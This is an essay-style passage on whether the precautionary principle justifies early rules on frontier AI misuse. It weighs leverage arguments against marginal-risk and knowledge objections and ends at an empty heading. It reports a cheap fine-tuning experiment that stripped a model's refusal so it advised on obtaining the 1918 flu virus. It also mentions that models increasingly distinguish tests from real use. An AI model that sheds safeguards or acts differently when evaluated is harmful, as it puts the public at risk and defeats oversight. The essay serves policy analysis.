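# The precautionary principle and frontier AI: acting early against misuse, and the risk of overreacting to conjecture

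## The precautionary principle and how it came to be applied to AI

The precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay measures against serious harm. Diplomats and lawyers developed it in the 1980s and 1990s for environmental hazards, whose effects may become clear only when it is too late to prevent them. Since about 2023, scientists, lawyers and legislators have applied the same reasoning to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

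In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a new AI model, and its testers tell a regulator that the model may help someone with little training make a weapon that could kill thousands. They add that they cannot prove this, because nobody has made such a weapon with the model's help and it would be unethical to run the experiment that would settle the question. The regulator can allow the release, require extra safeguards, delay it for more tests, or forbid it.

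Several companies faced much the same choice in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, testing before release could not rule out that some new models would give novices meaningful help towards developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, but the tests could not show whether those safeguards prevented any misuse.

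### From Rio to Brussels

The principle first gained international recognition in the World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982. Its best-known wording is in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." for putting off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

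Principle 15 is narrower than it may look. The damage has to be serious or irreversible, the measure has to be worth its cost, and states need act only "according to their capabilities". Above all, the principle rules out only incomplete proof as a sole reason for inaction, so a government can still decline to act because the remedy is too expensive.

In January 1998, 32 treaty negotiators, activists, lawyers and scientists from the United States, Canada and Europe met for three days at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the participants' statement and reasons in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Participants objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what hurt them.

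Their own rule applies to "threats of harm", without specifying how serious the harm must be. Precautionary measures "should be taken" even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and the person who proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The rule drops the requirement that measures be cost-effective. The remaining checks are procedural, requiring decisions to be open and democratic and to consider every alternative, including no action. The signatories meant the rule to apply to "all human endeavors", which covers software as well as solvents.

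The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, then tried to turn the idea into something officials could use. It published its guidelines as the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), partly in order to stop governments from passing off trade protection as caution. Officials must first identify a possible harmful effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. The principle comes into play only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. Any measure they then take has to meet six conditions:

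- It must be proportional to the level of protection that the society has chosen. The Commission rejected zero risk as a target and told officials to look for milder options than a ban, though it allowed that a ban is sometimes the only adequate response.
- It must not discriminate, so comparable situations get comparable treatment.
- It must be consistent with measures already in force in similar fields where the data are complete.
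- Officials must compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting. Money is only part of this comparison, and the protection of health outweighs economic considerations.
- Officials must review the measure as the science develops. It stays in force while the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high, which makes it provisional without giving it an expiry date.
- It must be able to settle who has to produce the missing evidence.

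The Commission was careful about that last condition and declined to require approval before sale for all products. Medicines, pesticides and food additives already needed such approval, which makes the producer show that the product is safe. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the guidelines, whether to require this of other products is decided case by case.

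In its guidelines, the European Commission also accepted that doing nothing can be a proper response to an uncertain danger, and it counted funding research and warning the public as precautionary measures. Prohibition is therefore only one of many precautionary options, which matters for later arguments about AI. European judges have since refused to uphold measures that rest on "mere conjecture".

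### Harm, evidence and remedy

These texts all specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be, and what remedy follows. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, says that in most formulations the principle applies when both the harm and the evidence reach a threshold. The formulations differ most in the remedy.

| Text | How bad the harm | How much evidence | What remedy |
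|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, which must not wait for certainty |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links still unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects incompatible with the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern, after a scientific evaluation | Anything from research to a ban, under six conditions |

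Weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's, permit action without proof of harm. Strong versions, such as Wingspread's, call for action and shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead. The Commission's guidelines follow the weak version in general and the strong version for a few classes of product.

A regulator's options for dealing with a worrying AI model depend heavily on which version of the precautionary principle she follows. Mass death is serious enough for any version to apply. Under a weak version, she may order safeguards, but she must show that their benefits justify the burdens. She may also allow the release, as long as she has a better reason than the lack of proof that the model is dangerous. Under a strong version, the company cannot release the model until it shows that the model will not help anyone commit mass harm.

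A company would struggle to show this for a frontier model. A drug maker can run a trial for a stated use, but a frontier model often has no clearly defined intended use, as staff of the California legislature observed in the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). This makes misuses hard to foresee. Bengio and colleagues report that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what a system will do in the world, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A strong version of the principle, read literally, therefore comes close to a ban on new frontier models. How close depends on the standard of proof, since a company can more easily satisfy a regulator that specified tests found no problems than prove that no user will ever find a way to misuse the model.

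### The move to AI

The models that count as frontier AI keep changing. In May 2025, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples, and newer models have since displaced all four. The committee added that frontier models are generally those that take the most computing power to train. The definition matters for precaution because any rule about frontier models applies, by design, to the systems that people have had the least time to study.

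Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. It differs from harm that a system causes without anyone asking it to, for instance by giving false medical advice or escaping its operators' control. Bengio and colleagues call misuse "malicious use" and divide it into four categories: criminal content such as scams and fake intimate images, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons.

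The risk of misuse also depends on people's intentions and abilities, which regulators of chemicals seldom have to estimate. A solvent is toxic whatever anyone intends, but a model that explains laboratory procedures causes harm only when someone with a motive, the materials and enough skill uses it. The European Commission could point to standard ways of allowing for uncertainty about a substance, such as testing it on animals and then adding a safety factor for the differences between animals and people. There is no comparable way to allow for uncertainty about how many people want to commit mass murder and would succeed with slightly better instructions.

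Calls to reverse the burden of proof nevertheless came early. In 2023 prominent researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for safety protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause did not happen. Later that year a group of scientists from China and several Western countries proposed that developers of the most advanced models show regulators, before deployment, that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. Like the Wingspread Statement, both proposals place the burden of proof on those developing the technology.

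The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue explicitly in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must regulate the danger of human extinction from AI, even though scientists do not agree on its probability. They reason that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that the human right to life obliges states to guard against threats to life. The argument depends heavily on the right to life, because Rio's wording alone removes an excuse for delay but does not create a duty to regulate. They also acknowledge that the principle's exact legal boundaries are still disputed. Because they focus on extinction, and mainly on the control of AI systems, their argument applies only partly to misuse.

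Ethics Unwrapped doubts that the precautionary principle can be applied to AI. It argues that AI clearly passes the harm threshold but may not pass the evidence threshold, because experts disagree so sharply about the future. Even if AI passes both, dangers must still be weighed against benefits, and the principle does not make that weighing any more certain. That seems right as far as it goes, but the principle was drafted to guide decisions when proof is lacking, not to supply the proof.

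### What it means not to know

"Not proven" covers several different conditions. Decision theorists speak of risk when the odds are known and of uncertainty when they are not. An insurer with a million drivers on its books faces risk: past claims show roughly how many will crash next year. A regulator asking whether someone will use a chatbot to start an epidemic faces uncertainty, because there is no series of past cases to count. (Writers on AI commonly use "risk" for both.)

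The difference matters when weighing a harm against the cost of preventing it. With known odds, one can multiply the probability of the harm by its size and compare the product with that cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would kill 100,000 people. At a yearly probability of one in a thousand, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. At one in a million, it is one death every ten years. A safeguard that is well worth its cost at the higher probability may not be at the lower one, and when nobody can say which is nearer the truth, the calculation cannot show whether to adopt it. Some decision rules do not use odds, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

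Surveys do not fill the gap. Druzin and colleagues cite one from 2022 in which over a third of the researchers asked thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. The figure is useful, but it measures researchers' opinions and is not based on a record of past losses like the insurer's claims.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Ethics Unwrapped quotes, says some of the hardest cases for the principle arise when an activity has large benefits but could lead to a catastrophe whose probability is difficult or impossible to specify. Frontier AI meets all of these conditions.

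Evidence also varies in strength. A conjecture is a claim of harm supported only by reasoning or imagination. Observed harm has happened and been documented. Laboratory experiments, tests of what a model can do, and studies comparing people with and without AI help fall between the two and are best called indirect evidence.

In 2022, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, researchers altered an AI system built to design new drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them new molecules that might be deadlier than any known agent. This is more than conjecture, since the system did produce the list, but it is only indirect evidence of a weapons threat, because the experiment did not test whether anyone could make, store or spread the agents.

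The evidence is stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others. The committee's staff wrote in May 2025 that frontier risks were "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. That description was too broad to fit all of them, and it has become less accurate since. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found robust empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media, and reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. For other dangers, especially those that depend on future capabilities, they had only modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Anyone who argues about "acting on conjecture" therefore has to specify which kind of misuse they mean.

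### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about the dangers emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The previous edition, from January 2025, had warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". Entrenchment is a more serious concern, because an unnecessary rule does little harm if it is easy to repeal but may do a great deal if it is not. The 2026 edition does not recommend erring on either side.

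The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, stressed the danger of delay more strongly. In its *Preliminary Report*, launched in July 2026, the panel warned that the clear scientific evidence governments need to govern AI well may arrive too late to use.

Part of the difficulty is that leading systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft and put into effect. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. The review promised in the Commission's 2000 guidelines relies on researchers gradually coming to understand a product. That is reasonable for a pesticide, which stays the same while people study it. But by the time researchers understand one frontier model, its developer may have replaced it with another to which their findings only partly apply.

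Some politicians see both the case for acting early and the case for waiting for evidence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. He wrote in his veto letter that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe", but he also refused to settle for a solution without an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. That same year, the European Union went ahead with its AI Act, which includes testing and reporting duties for the most powerful models.

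Three positions have formed in response. Supporters of early rules hold that when a misuse could kill vast numbers of people and could not be undone, governments should require safeguards before it has ever happened. Critics reply that rules based on conjecture impose heavy burdens, block real benefits and stay in force after the fears behind them have faded, so governments should act on demonstrable harms. Advocates of evidence-seeking rules would require developers to test, document and report now, and would base any stricter limits on the results.

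## The case for early rules

People who want rules on frontier AI before any disaster has happened argue that mass killing takes both a motive and the ability to act on it, and that hardly anyone outside governments and armies has had both. A tool that supplies the ability changes this, because the rare person with the motive no longer needs years of training or a team of experts. The argument depends on leverage, the degree to which a technology multiplies what one person or a small group can do, for good or ill.

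### From rare materials to common knowledge

The argument predates chatbots. *Why the future doesn't need us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), compared twentieth-century weapons with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first. Atomic bombs had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had generally required large programmes. Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither rare materials nor large programmes, and that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication added to the danger because an engineered virus, unlike a bomb, copies itself, so a small effort could cause unlimited harm. Joy considered the world lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years,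 had not been a molecular biologist.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions, on the reasoning that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy. He expected molecular assemblers, machines that build things from individual molecules, within about 20 years, but they have not arrived.

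In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more exact by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and they could hardly have removed glass and metal from the world. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but nobody could have known that before doing the physics.

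Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

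The people at the far end of that range of motives, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, most of whom lack the means to do much harm.

Whether these people threaten civilisation depends on how much a single attack can destroy, as well as on how easy the weapon is to make. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive, according to Bostrom. If the same team could make a pathogen in that time that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

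Bostrom also explains why changing people's motives would help little. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a new weapon would need to cause devastation; it could be one or hundreds of thousands. If each power of ten is about equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers lowers that number by only 0.3 of a power of ten. When the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, this reduces the risk by the 5 or 10 per cent that Bostrom considers plausible. Society therefore has to limit people's ability to cause devastation, or catch them before they act.

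Catching people before they do harm could require very intrusive surveillance. Bostrom sketches a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not recommend it, and says he has left its dangers largely undiscussed. But supporters of early rules can use the sketch to argue for them on grounds of liberty, since controlling a handful of companies' models now is much less intrusive than watching billions of people later.

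Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was more sceptical that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance. The thought experiment establishes that a black ball is possible, but regulators cannot use it to tell how close AI has come to producing one.

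### The loner and the virologist

Amodei applied this reasoning to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude models, so he is writing about a danger in his own company's products.

Amodei adds that the ability to release a plague and the motive to do so may be negatively correlated, which protects the public. Someone who could release one today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the "disturbed loner" the ability of a virologist.

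There have been exceptions. The biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and in 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway. Aum also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed, even though one member had training in virology.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei's claim. He replies that as long as attacks are difficult, only capable people will succeed at them, whatever the correlation between ability and motive in the wider population. If attacks became easy, he predicts, less capable people would start to commit them, as they already commit school shootings. His prediction is plausible, but nobody can test it for biological weapons without waiting for attacks to happen.

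Amodei worries less about a model that recites textbook facts than about one that coaches an average person for weeks or months, points out mistakes and explains how to correct them, much as technical support helps a customer fix a broken computer.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, though he has rarely heard it, is that people who could use a model for an attack may not want to. A biological attack takes patience, could infect the attacker, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Killers also follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, but no change in technology explains the shift. Amodei himself would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks the risk is serious over a few years and millions of people, because fashions change and a single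 attack could kill millions. Bostrom likewise expects a method of mass destruction to attract more people once somebody has used it.

### From one capable person to twenty

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people in a country want to commit mass murder and 1 in 1,000 of them is able to. If AI raises that share to 1 in 50, the number of capable people rises from one to 20, even though no more people want to kill. If each capable person has a 5 per cent chance of carrying out an attack within ten years, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack in that decade rises from 5 per cent to about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

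But raising the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 takes a lot of help. Suppose an attack has five steps (planning it, getting the materials, making the agent, storing it and spreading it) and an untrained person has a 1 in 4 chance of managing each. The chance of managing all five is then (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

| What AI changes | Chance of managing all five steps | Capable people among 1,000 |
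|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| One step becomes certain | About 1 in 250 | 4 |
| Two steps become certain | About 1 in 60 | 16 |
| Every step goes from 25 to 46 per cent | About 1 in 50 | 20 |

If a model completely solves one step, four obstacles remain, and the number of capable people rises only from one to four. If one of the remaining steps is impossible without a laboratory or a controlled ingredient, the number is zero, whatever information the model provides. Moderate help with every step is more dangerous than perfect help with one, which is a good reason to worry more about a model that guides users through the whole process than about leaked instructions for a single step. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, someone who is good at one step is likely to be good at others, so the real figures could be quite different.

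### Bad ideas without bad intentions

Leverage also makes accidents by well-meaning people more damaging. Joy warned of accidents as well as abuses, and so does the scientist Nielsen (2024) in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* Nielsen asks whether anyone will discover "recipes for ruin", simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. He includes accidental damage, and cites researchers who unintentionally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, far deadlier.

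An amateur might believe that he can rid his region of mosquitoes with an engineered microbe. In the past he would have failed at the first experiment, which would have protected his neighbours. If an AI system designs the microbe, orders the parts and corrects his errors, he may release it before any expert has looked at the theory behind it. The same could happen with the climate. Bostrom advises researchers not to develop forms of climate engineering that would let random individuals drastically change the climate on their own.

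Some safeguards that work against criminals would not stop this amateur. The threat of prison would not deter someone who expects to be thanked, and a filter that screens for malice would not catch him. But a competent AI adviser might warn him that his plan is dangerous, and he might listen. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

Strictly speaking, the amateur's scheme is not misuse, because he has no harmful purpose. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) explicitly exclude accidents and incompetence from the term. A law that applies only to malicious users would therefore not cover him, but one that regulates dangerous capabilities could.

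### Where to break the chain

Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" with three stages at which society can intervene. First, someone acquires the necessary capabilities, including some unrelated to AI, and carries out the misuse. Next, the misuse causes harm, for instance when people read a false message and believe it. Finally, society responds by punishing the offender or changing its rules.

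They generally prefer to intervene at the later stages of misuse. A company that trains a model often cannot tell whether a person asking how to break into a network is a criminal or a security professional. Police and courts know much more by the time they act, so they can avoid burdening innocent users. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid health programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they had been written. Partly in response, the US government's portal for public comments added tests to screen out automated submissions. The model had greatly increased what one person could do, but an inexpensive fix afterwards was good enough.

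Anderljung and Hazell argue that early restrictions on capabilities are warranted when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Nuclear weapons show why the first two conditions matter. Nobody can reliably defend a city against them, and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to stop the capability from spreading.

To judge whether a restriction does more good than harm, they multiply two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the share of the benefit that it destroys. A score above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys benefit. If a model's expected harm is a tenth of its benefit, a filter that prevents 60 per cent of the harm and loses 2 per cent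 of the benefit scores 0.1 × 60/2 = 3. A filter that prevents the same harm but loses 12 per cent of the benefit scores 0.5, so it does more harm than good.

Nobody knows the value ratio for a catastrophe that has never happened. The formula is still useful for choosing between two filters for the same model, because the ratio is the same for both.

The chain also weakens the case for rules aimed only at AI. A list of toxic molecules harms nobody until someone makes and spreads the toxin. For that threat, Anderljung and Hazell think measures outside AI, such as screening orders for chemical synthesis, probably matter more than controls on models. Amodei supports compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes, but alongside safeguards on AI, because any single barrier may fail.

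### Regulating the technology itself

In 2024 the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, set out a legal version of the case for acting early. They would regulate AI as a technology, from design and training through to release, as well as its applications. A rule about applications might cover how a bank uses AI to decide on loans, while a rule about the technology would apply to the model before anyone had decided what to use it for.

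They give four reasons:

- Some risks are inherent in the technology and exist wherever it operates.
- A single system of oversight is more efficient than a separate law for each danger, and leaves fewer gaps.
- Developers cannot guarantee that people will use a general-purpose system as intended, and regulators often cannot police every later use.
- New harms may emerge that no legislator foresaw, and general oversight has some chance of catching them.

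The point about unintended uses applies most directly to misuse, and Arbel and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers asked a language model, which Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million, how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The experiment is therefore good evidence that users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, but much weaker evidence that an amateur could build the weapon.

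They mainly propose approval in advance. A company could need a licence before developing a new AI system or using AI in a new context, and might have to justify the system's safety, accuracy and transparency. They consider lawsuits and prosecutions too weak on their own, because victims may not be able to trace the harm, enforcement is slow and penalties may not deter. They do not want to ban AI, which they compare with nuclear power and research on deadly viruses, useful activities that governments do not leave open to everyone. They base part of their case on maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes.

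The leverage argument supports early control of the few models that might help someone kill on a large scale, but not a licence for every new system and every new context, which would extend well beyond frontier models. Several of the risks that Arbel and colleagues list, such as discrimination and unemployment, have nothing to do with a lone attacker.

Amodei is more cautious about legislation. He would begin with laws that make companies disclose their safety practices and the problems they find, and add stricter rules if the evidence of danger grows, though he thinks it may soon be time for a targeted law on biological weapons. He does not expect voluntary restraint to last. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons, which make up close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users for some models. A competitor that drops its classifiers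 saves that money while the public bears the added risk, and a law that applied to every company would remove the temptation to do so.

### When defenders gain the same leverage

The main objection to the leverage argument is that AI strengthens defenders too. Defenders greatly outnumber people who want to commit mass murder, and they usually have more money. If AI helps both sides equally, the public may be no less safe than before.

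This objection is strong in computer security. A program that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can repair it and send the repair to millions of machines. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that defenders could eventually become invulnerable with enough effort, if flawless code is possible. They also cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. Amodei has some hope that defence can keep up with attack in this field, even though AI-led cyberattacks have already happened.

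Spam filtering works because when an email provider improves its filter, all its customers benefit at once. Many software repairs spread much more slowly. Suppose an attacker and a software company discover the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs a few hours to exploit it. The company takes three days to issue a repair, and a hospital with old equipment takes two months to install it. In the meantime, the attacker needs to find only one hospital without the repair. Better AI might cut the company's three days to one, but it would do less to shorten the hospital's two months, which depend on staff, budgets and the need to keep machines running.

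Defence is even harder in biology. An infectious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly across whole populations. Amodei wants more investment in early detection, air purification and rapid vaccines, but expects them to offer only limited protection for now. Joy thought that shields against the new technologies would come too late and have side effects as dangerous as the threats. That may be true of defences against the self-replicating machines he had in mind, but it does not seem to apply to air purification.

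Some recipes for ruin may be extremely difficult to defend against, whatever other technologies society has. Nielsen calls these "dominant". The danger of other recipes depends on circumstances. For example, a pathogen that would kill much of one population may not harm another that is already immune. The order of inventions therefore matters, and Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first. On this view, even a short delay is worthwhile if people use it to build defences.

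The case for early rules is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for most cybercrime. Limiting access to a capability may be the best protection available when an attack would spread faster than any response. But if repairs spread quickly, holding back a model may do more harm than good, because defenders also lose the tool.

The risk of misuse is also hardest to prove where the danger is greatest. Nielsen points out that the most direct way to convince people of a catastrophic risk is to describe in detail how the catastrophe could happen, but that most people who could write such a description are wisely reluctant to publish it. He is writing about superintelligent AI, but the same problem arises with weapons. A company with good reason to think its model could help someone start an epidemic cannot publish the full evidence, so outsiders have to take much of the warning on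 trust.

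## The case against rules based on conjecture

Critics of early rules expect anyone who proposes a rule on AI models to show that the danger is real and that the rule would reduce it, because such a rule restricts companies and users who have done nothing wrong. They disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Some would leave AI alone until it has done visible damage, while others would regulate particular uses now or spend public money on defences.

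### What AI adds to existing tools

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond that of existing tools, such as search engines. If a chatbot explains how a virus spreads and any library book on the subject does too, the chatbot adds little risk. Many critics hold that only this added risk can justify a new rule, and that someone has to measure it first.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out how to do this. They had open-weight models in mind, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. To show that such models make some kind of misuse more dangerous, a researcher has to:

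1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. establish how large the risk is without the models;
3. establish how well existing defences deal with it;
4. give evidence of what the models add, allowing for that risk and those defences;
5. judge how easily society could improve its defences, including with AI;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. This did not make the six wrong, they added, but those studies alone did not show that open models increase the risk to society.

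Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding flaws in software, because attackers and defenders had long used automated tools for this and defenders could use AI models too. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but an adapted open model lets someone with no editing skill make them of a chosen person, sometimes on a phone. Several cases had already caused clear harm. It was too late to stop the general models from spreading, but they thought a crackdown on versions tailored to this purpose was "feasible and warranted". Applying the marginal-risk test can therefore lead someone to support a new rule.

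Martin Casado turned the test into a condition for legislation. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argues that governments should depart from existing rules for computer systems only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and has a financial interest in lighter rules. His definition of marginal risk is stricter than that of Kapoor and colleagues, because it covers only new classes of risk that require a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms once did. If AI made ordinary fraud ten times as common, Kapoor and colleagues would count the whole increase, but Casado might not, because fraud is not a new class of risk.

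In the meantime, Casado's firm, a16z, would rely on existing law. *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It’s Used* proposes applying criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law to people who use AI to break the law, and giving enforcement agencies the money to do so. Where those laws fall short, legislators could add new ones based on evidence of marginal risk.

Supporters of early rules can reply that a missing measurement supports neither side. Kapoor and colleagues found too little evidence that open models add risk, which is different from finding that they add none. If legislators may act only after someone has measured the risk, and no law requires anyone to measure it, a company may benefit from not measuring it. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their test covers only known kinds of misuse and does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing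 a model.

The assessed risk of a new model also depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by 10 per cent over the previous model, and regulators act only on increases of 20 per cent or more. No single release would lead to a rule, yet after ten releases the novice's chance would be 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Regulators can avoid this by comparing every model with the tools people had before AI, but then they can no longer dismiss a new model by pointing out that an older one is nearly as dangerous.

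### Rules aimed at the wrong target

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that no central planner can gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Some critics apply this argument to AI. They say nobody knows yet how people will use the technology or what will go wrong, so regulators who write rules early will aim them at the wrong thing.

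In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the example of early laws that required a man with a flag to walk in front of cars. Legislators were thinking of runaway horses, but an engine was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch the man instead of the car, so they were unprepared when cars began to drive without him.

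Howell thinks governments are making a similar mistake with language models. According to AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), current rules grew out of risk frameworks that were made for older "big data" systems and do not suit models like ChatGPT. Howell points out that a drug company has contracts with the firms that distribute its medicines, but the developer of a language model often has no control over the people who build on it.

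Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain why this makes rules hard to write. A program that predicts which borrowers will default has one task, so an examiner can test it on past loans that the developer kept out of its training and count the errors. A language model has no single task to test, since the same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and each use raises different concerns. A legislator who tries to cover them all has to leave out the details that make each one risky, and is left with technical properties such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. These are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm, and the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

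Wang and Barocas would regulate uses and their effects, turn to technical measures sparingly, and also look for ways to reduce harm outside the AI system. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) also prefers rules for specific uses, together with ways to compensate people after they have been hurt. She accepts that this approach will allow some harm, which she considers inevitable while society learns about new applications.

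Learning from mistakes works well when the mistakes are small. A company can withdraw an error-prone AI legal assistant and compensate its customers, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Howell told Pethokoukis that a Stanford group had counted only 123 cases of harm from AI in 2023, a tiny share of all uses. This count of past incidents is reassuring about everyday use, but it cannot rule out a rare catastrophe.

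The knowledge argument is also much weaker when a rule names a specific harm. Regulators cannot foresee everything people will do with a language model, but they can still see that a model that guides a novice through making a virus is dangerous. The argument is a stronger objection to the broad licensing that Arbel and colleagues propose for new systems and new contexts than to a narrow rule on biological weapons.

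Compensation has limits as well. Arbel and colleagues raised the difficulty of tracing harm. *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* also points out that AI's harms tend to be systemic and large, and that some are still only risks. Even a successful claim may be worthless after a mass killing. At an illustrative $10 million a life, an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion, far more than most companies could pay.

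One can accept Howell's point about ignorance and still want rules. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, agree that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI. They propose "management-based" regulation, in which the law requires companies to find and manage their own risks. Companies can then adapt their precautions as the technology changes, but the public has to rely on regulators to notice when those precautions are poor.

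### Fear and the ordinary weighing of costs

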